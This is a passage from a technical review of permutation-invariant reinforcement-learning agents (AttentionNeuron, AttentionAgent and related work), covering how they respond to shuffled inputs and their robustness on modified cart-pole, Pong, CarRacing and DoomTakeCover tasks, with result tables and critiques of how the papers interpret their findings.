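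This explains the direction of the cart-pole and Ant results, but not why performance drops so much more in cart-pole. Perhaps the cart-pole agent loses more time with each lapse because it has to swing the pole up again after a fall.

Pong is harder to explain, because its sensory neurons have no LSTM. If a reshuffle rearranged all four stored frames together, the code would not change. If it rearranged only new frames, each neuron would receive a mix of patches from different parts of the screen for only three steps. Three bad steps in every 200 seem too few to turn a perfect score into −2, unless small mistakes lead to situations that the agent cannot handle. Cloned policies are prone to this because they learn from a teacher that rarely makes such mistakes.

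The design is another reason to suspect that the Pong agent depends on familiar situations. Its inputs do not include each patch's position on the screen, and a patch containing the ball can look the same in many places. The agent may therefore rely on incidental clues, such as the ball's exact offset within its patch, or on rallies that closely resemble the teacher's. Testing it from unusual starting positions would help show whether it does.

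### What the code contains

Tang and Ha used linear regression on shuffled episodes to try to recover the original cart-pole inputs from the 16-number code. R² measures how much of an input's variation the regression reproduces, and 1 is a perfect fit. R² was 0.63 for the cosine of the pole's angle, 0.62 for the cart's speed, 0.55 for the pole's speed, 0.35 for the cart's position and 0.23 for the sine of the angle.

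The code thus contains a partial record of the inputs. The sine shows which way the pole is leaning, so its low value is surprising in a balancing task. But the policy needs only enough information to choose an action, which it computes as a weighted sum of the code. That sum can be right even if the code is not enough to reconstruct each sensor reading.

For Pong, Tang and Ha used t-SNE, which plots similar codes close together in two dimensions. One cluster contained moments when the paddle had moved to the bottom of the screen and stayed there, and another contained moments when the ball was out of sight. In CarRacing, the 1,024 queries gave their highest weights to only 10 to 20 different patches at each step, mostly along the edges of the road. Shuffling did not change which parts of the scene received these weights.

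All three analyses show that the code reflects relevant features of the game. None of them tested whether changing the code changes the action, so they do not show which features the policy uses. AttentionAgent's highlighted patches have the same limitation.

### Patch size and the order of actions

AttentionNeuron ignores the order of the patches but not the order of the pixels inside them. Patches of 6 × 6 pixels worked well and 4 × 4 worked to some extent, while single pixels failed. Smaller patches also require more computation. In CarRacing, using single pixels would increase the attention matrix from about 262,000 entries to 9.4 million.

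The actions still have a fixed order. If someone swapped the wires to two motors, the agent would send its commands to the wrong joints. Tang and Ha suggest that an agent would need feedback from the environment, including the reward, to learn what each output does.

### Averaging instead of attention

Pedersen and Risi show that invariance does not require attention. They identify two conditions. No trained weight may depend on an input's position, and the network must combine its inputs into a representation that does not grow with their number. They feed each input to its own copy of a small recurrent network and average the outputs. A second recurrent network, the integrator, processes the average, and further layers turn the result into an action.

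Tang and Ha tested the permutation-invariant agent on an easier cart-pole task, in which it only has to keep the pole balanced. It scored 482 when the order of its inputs changed every five steps, compared with 485 when the order stayed fixed for the episode. A standard recurrent network scored 173 with random but fixed orders and 23 with reshuffling every five steps. In the permutation-invariant agent, the network attached to each input also has a memory, and recordings show these networks quickly exchanging roles after a reshuffle. Memory attached to an input can therefore recover fast enough to cope with frequent reshuffling, at least with four inputs and a simple task.

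A version with no memory anywhere scored about 496 at every reshuffling rate, as the mathematics predicts, because it has no stored state that reshuffling could mismatch with its inputs. The task therefore didn't require memory, but memory made the search much easier. Without memory in the input networks, evolution often failed to find a solution within 5,000 generations, whereas the full model needed only hundreds.

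Pedersen and Risi also extended the design to the outputs, replacing the last layers with identical recurrent units, one for each action. The agent coped, without using the reward, with any order of actions that stayed fixed during an episode, but it did worse the more often the order changed. After each change, it has to act at random until it finds out what its outputs do. One attempt is enough when there are only two opposite actions, but a robot with many motors could need a long time.

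Identical output units receive identical inputs, so only differences in their memories can make them act differently. In *Structurally Flexible Neural Networks*, Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2024) use the term "symmetry dilemma" for the problem that units must be interchangeable to provide invariance but must take on different roles to be useful. They gave the input, hidden and output parts of the network separate sets of shared weights, made the connections random and sparse, and added the reward as an extra signal. Networks with the same evolved weights could then learn three control tasks with different numbers of inputs and actions.

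### Later versions of AttentionNeuron

Recent work has focused on training AttentionNeuron faster. In *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) replaced each key K with K² + 2K + Q|1 + K|, where Q is the queries. They trained the original and modified versions on one workstation until the scores levelled off.

| Task | Iterations, original | Iterations, modified | Days, original | Days, modified |
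|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 14,000 | 5,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Ant | 15,000 | 5,000 | 36 | 9 |
| CarRacing | 4,000 | 700 | 73 | 25 |
| Pong (cloned) | 90,000 | 9,000 | 16 | 2 |

The modified agents' scores, such as 512 in cart-pole and 2582 in Ant, were close to those in the 2021 paper. In CarRacing, each iteration took about twice as long, so training time fell by less than the number of iterations did. Muzaffar and colleagues say that the layer remains invariant, but their score tables do not compare ordered with shuffled inputs. It is also unclear from the formula how the 16 queries in cart-pole combine with the five keys. If the program paired them by position, the order of the inputs would matter again.

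Adeel and Bilal (2026) use a similar formula in *Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics* and ran Tang and Ha's code for comparison. After their longest cart-pole training, the original scored 340 with or without shuffling, well below the published 472, while the modified version scored 538 in the normal order and 536 when shuffled. Early in training, the modified version scored 428 in the normal order but 267 when shuffled, while the original scored 279 both ways. An exactly invariant layer should not show this gap, so the modified agent may have learned to tolerate shuffling during training instead of being invariant by design.

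Researchers have also tested order-invariance in agents that receive a list of objects instead of raw sensor readings. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play 13 Atari games from the type, position and velocity of every object. This problem is easier than Tang and Ha's because each input is labeled. Shuffling the list had almost no effect on a transformer that averaged its outputs, while an ordinary network lost 85–93% of its performance. But the same transformer lost half its performance when the researchers shifted the whole scene slightly, because the shift changed every object's coordinates. Measuring positions from the player's character instead of the corner of the screen removed almost all of that loss.

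## Robustness: which changes the agents survive

The way AttentionNeuron calculates its code guarantees the same result for any order of its inputs. Tang and Ha also use "robust" to mean that their agents keep a good score when the scenery changes. The proof of order-independence doesn't cover scenery changes. Reordering the patches leaves the pixels inside each patch unchanged, but a new background changes the pixels, and therefore the keys and values, so only tests can show how well an agent copes with it.

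### Six modified games

In 2020, Tang and colleagues trained AttentionAgent on the original games, then tested it on modified versions without further training (a zero-shot test). They set one rule for the modifications, which was that these must not change the task or hide information the agent needs. They made three changes to CarRacing:

- **Colours:** At the start of each episode, the program added one random number between −0.2 and 0.2 to the colour values of the road and another to those of the grass.
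- **Side bars:** Black bars, each 75 pixels wide, covered the left and right edges of a 1,000-pixel window.
- **Blob:** A red blob stayed at a fixed position ahead and to the right of the car. The track runs anticlockwise, so the blob covered little of the road there.

The scores are averages over 100 episodes, with standard deviations. The researchers reran the older agents for this test, so some of the original scores differ from the published ones.

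| Agent | Original | Colours | Side bars | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |

AttentionAgent lost about 5% of its score with the new colours and less than 2% with the bars or the blob. The world model lost 82% with the bars. All three older agents did much worse with the new colours, and their large standard deviations suggest that some colours hardly affected their scores while others lowered them severely.

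Tang and colleagues write that their agent, AttentionAgent, generalises well to all the modifications "while the baselines fail". This overstates the result for the blob modification, where the genetic algorithm kept 97% of its normal score and PPO kept 99%. PPO lost 10 points, fewer than the 16 AttentionAgent lost.

In DoomTakeCover, the researchers made the walls higher, changed the floor texture, or placed a blue blob with text near the top of the screen.

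| Agent | Original | Higher walls | New floor | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 | 218 ± 69 | 240 ± 63 |
| AttentionAgent | 1125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 | 1120 ± 613 | 1035 ± 627 |

The world model lost about three quarters of its score each time, while AttentionAgent stayed above the 750 points needed to solve the game. AttentionAgent's loss with higher walls is larger than chance would usually produce over 100 episodes, but its other two losses could easily be due to chance. The researchers compared it only with the world model and did not test Deep Innovation Protection, which had also solved this game.

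AttentionAgent may also have survived these changes because its controller hardly used the image. Pinto and Tavares suggested that the controller might rely on rhythmic movement and ignore the fireballs, in which case changes to the walls and floor would matter little. Policies that ignore the image can do well in some games. *KAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for visual changes, reports that a policy of always moving right and jumping succeeded in 59% of attempts at one task, although it earned far less total reward than trained policies.

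### Rare failures on ordinary tracks

An average over 100 episodes can miss rare but severe failures. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) measured these in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, comparing AttentionAgent with the world model on unmodified CarRacing tracks. Over two million trials, their average scores were almost equal (903 ± 49 for AttentionAgent and 899 ± 46 for the world model). But AttentionAgent scored below 150 about 2.5 times in 100,000, compared with 0.95 times for the world model.

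The worst tracks had abrupt changes in radius and angle between the checkpoints that define their shape. AttentionAgent therefore handled changes to the scenery better than the world model did, but handled certain rare road shapes worse. The standard deviation of its scores was more than three times the 15 points that Tang and colleagues measured over 100 episodes.

### Why ignoring pixels helps, and when it fails

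Tang and Ha attribute AttentionAgent's robustness to its inability to see details that could confuse it. The controller receives only ten positions, so a new floor texture can't affect it directly unless a patch of floor is selected. The world model, by contrast, learns to compress the whole image well enough to reconstruct it, so its code includes scenery irrelevant to the task. When the scenery changes, the code changes too, and the controller receives unfamiliar input. Tang and colleagues suggest that the genetic algorithm and PPO performed better after such changes because they trained their image processing and control together, which favours features that matter for the task.

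More recent research uses the same idea. *DeGuV* (2025), a method for robots that handle objects, divides the variation in an image into a part from relevant pixels and a part from distractions:

Var(image) = Var(relevant pixels) + Var(distractions)

Masking the distractions removes the last term, which leaves the policy with less variation to learn about.

This works only if the mask hides the right pixels. If AttentionAgent selects a patch containing a distraction, the controller receives that patch's position in the same form as any other, with nothing to show that it isn't part of the road. The attention bottleneck therefore protects the controller only from distractions in patches that aren't selected.

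The failures fit this account. The fake lane beside the road received the most votes, and the car followed it. When Tang and colleagues replaced the grass with a video of a cat, the agent, in their words, "stops to look at the cat". It did no better with footage of the arcade game *The King of Fighters* or with random noise.

Tang and colleagues concluded that much of the agent's robustness comes from "attending to the right thing, rather than from logical reasoning". They acknowledged that their modifications were "catered to attention-based methods". They had not changed the appearance of important objects, such as the fireballs, and expected that their agent might do as badly as other methods or worse if they did.

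Later benchmarks test a wider range of changes. *VIGOR* (2026) uses seven kinds of change, including new colours for the agent's own body, video backgrounds and a shifted camera. In *KAGE-Bench*, the loss of performance depended strongly on which feature changed. Good results with side bars and floor textures are therefore weak evidence that an agent will cope with other changes.

### Replacing the whole background

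Tang and Ha returned to the background problem in 2021 by placing AttentionNeuron in front of AttentionAgent's policy. The program arranges AttentionNeuron's 1,024 codes in a 32 × 32 grid. AttentionAgent's attention module selects ten cells and sends their positions to the controller.

Each code in the grid can draw on patches from anywhere on the screen, so the ten selected grid positions no longer show directly where the agent is "looking", which was the basis of AttentionAgent's interpretability. Tang and Ha instead displayed the patches that AttentionNeuron weighted most heavily.

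They trained this combined agent on the ordinary track and then replaced the grass with four images, labelled "KOF" (*The King of Fighters*), "Mt. Fuji", "Ukiyoe" (a style of Japanese woodblock print) and "DS". They also tested NetRand, which randomly perturbs the input layer during training so the policy can't depend on exact colours and textures.

| Agent | Original | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
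|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand + AttentionAgent | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
| AttentionNeuron + AttentionAgent | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

AttentionAgent alone failed on all four backgrounds. A car that visits no tiles loses 100 points over a full episode, so an average of −107 means the car sometimes also received the game's 100-point penalty for driving far off the track.

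Adding AttentionNeuron made a large difference. If an episode runs to the time limit, the combined agent's scores correspond to visiting about 75% of the track on KOF, 60% on Mt. Fuji, 76% on Ukiyoe and 27% on DS. Tang and Ha describe most of the drops as mild, although the agent lost 37% of its normal score on Mt. Fuji. It also scored 100 points less than AttentionAgent on the original track and no longer solved the game. As with cart-pole, they attribute the lower score to the time the agent needs to identify its inputs.

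Across the four backgrounds, AttentionNeuron with AttentionAgent averaged 495 and NetRand with AttentionAgent averaged 359, but this lead comes entirely from KOF. On the other three backgrounds, the NetRand combination averaged 496 and the AttentionNeuron combination 445. The NetRand combination was clearly better on Mt. Fuji, the two were level on Ukiyoe, and both did badly on DS.

### What causes the gain

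Tang and Ha suspect that AttentionNeuron learns a representation that leaves out irrelevant information. They link this to order-independence, writing that an agent generalises better when it has to make sense of a deliberately shuffled scene. But AttentionNeuron produces the same code for every order of the patches, so the policy can't learn anything new from shuffling them at the start of a training episode, and any benefit has to come from the structure of the layer.

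Two other facts cast doubt on order-independence as the explanation for the gain. AttentionAgent's attention module already ranks patches without using their positions, yet the agent failed on all four backgrounds. NetRand with AttentionAgent did well on two of them, even though Tang and Ha say it would fail if the screen were shuffled, so an agent can cope with a new background without being order-independent. Order-independence could still help, because AttentionNeuron uses the same weights for every patch and can't learn a separate rule for each part of the screen.

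AttentionNeuron also brought several other changes, any of which might have improved the scores:

- **Greyscale:** AttentionAgent received colour images, and red and white markers ranked among its most important patches. The new layer receives only brightness, so unfamiliar colours matter less.
- **Frame differences:** The keys depend on how each patch changes between frames. Plain grass produces differences of zero, and so does any picture that stays still on the screen, so the keys could not tell them apart. If the picture moves with the ground, its edges produce differences again. The values contain the picture in either case.
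- **Layer normalisation:** This operation shifts and rescales the numbers in each patch to a standard average and spread. For example, a patch with brightness values of 0.2 and 0.4 becomes identical to one with 0.6 and 0.8. A paper cited in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) has the title *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*.
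- **A rolling average:** The first version of the agent steered left and right even on straight roads. Tang and Ha suspected that this movement produced more informative frame differences, so they blended each code with the previous one to stop it. This might also smooth out brief distractions.
- **Size:** The three matrices of the new layer contain 4,208 weights, more than the whole of the original AttentionAgent.

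Tang and Ha do not report an experiment that separates the effect of order-independence from that of the input processing. A useful test would be to train AttentionAgent on normalised greyscale images and frame differences, without AttentionNeuron. If it then coped with the new backgrounds, order-independence would have little to do with the gain.

Variety in training is another way to make agents more robust. *KAGE-Bench* found that performance dropped less on new backgrounds when agents had trained on more varied ones. NetRand creates variety artificially, which may be why it helped AttentionAgent on three of the four backgrounds.

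The problem remains open, and *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that researchers have tested many of the proposed solutions mainly in simulation. One exception is *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026), which adds a network to clean up the image before it reaches the policy. When a robot had to put a cube into a box, the added network raised its successes under motion blur from 1 to 19 out of 20 attempts. In a dim room with added noise, successes rose from 0 to 18.

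The policy was the same in both conditions, so the improvement must come from the added image-cleaning network. The 2021 comparison can't isolate a cause, because adding AttentionNeuron also changed the image format and required a newly trained policy. But the image-cleaning network had trained on pairs of images that included disturbances, whereas Tang and Ha's agent had seen only the original track.
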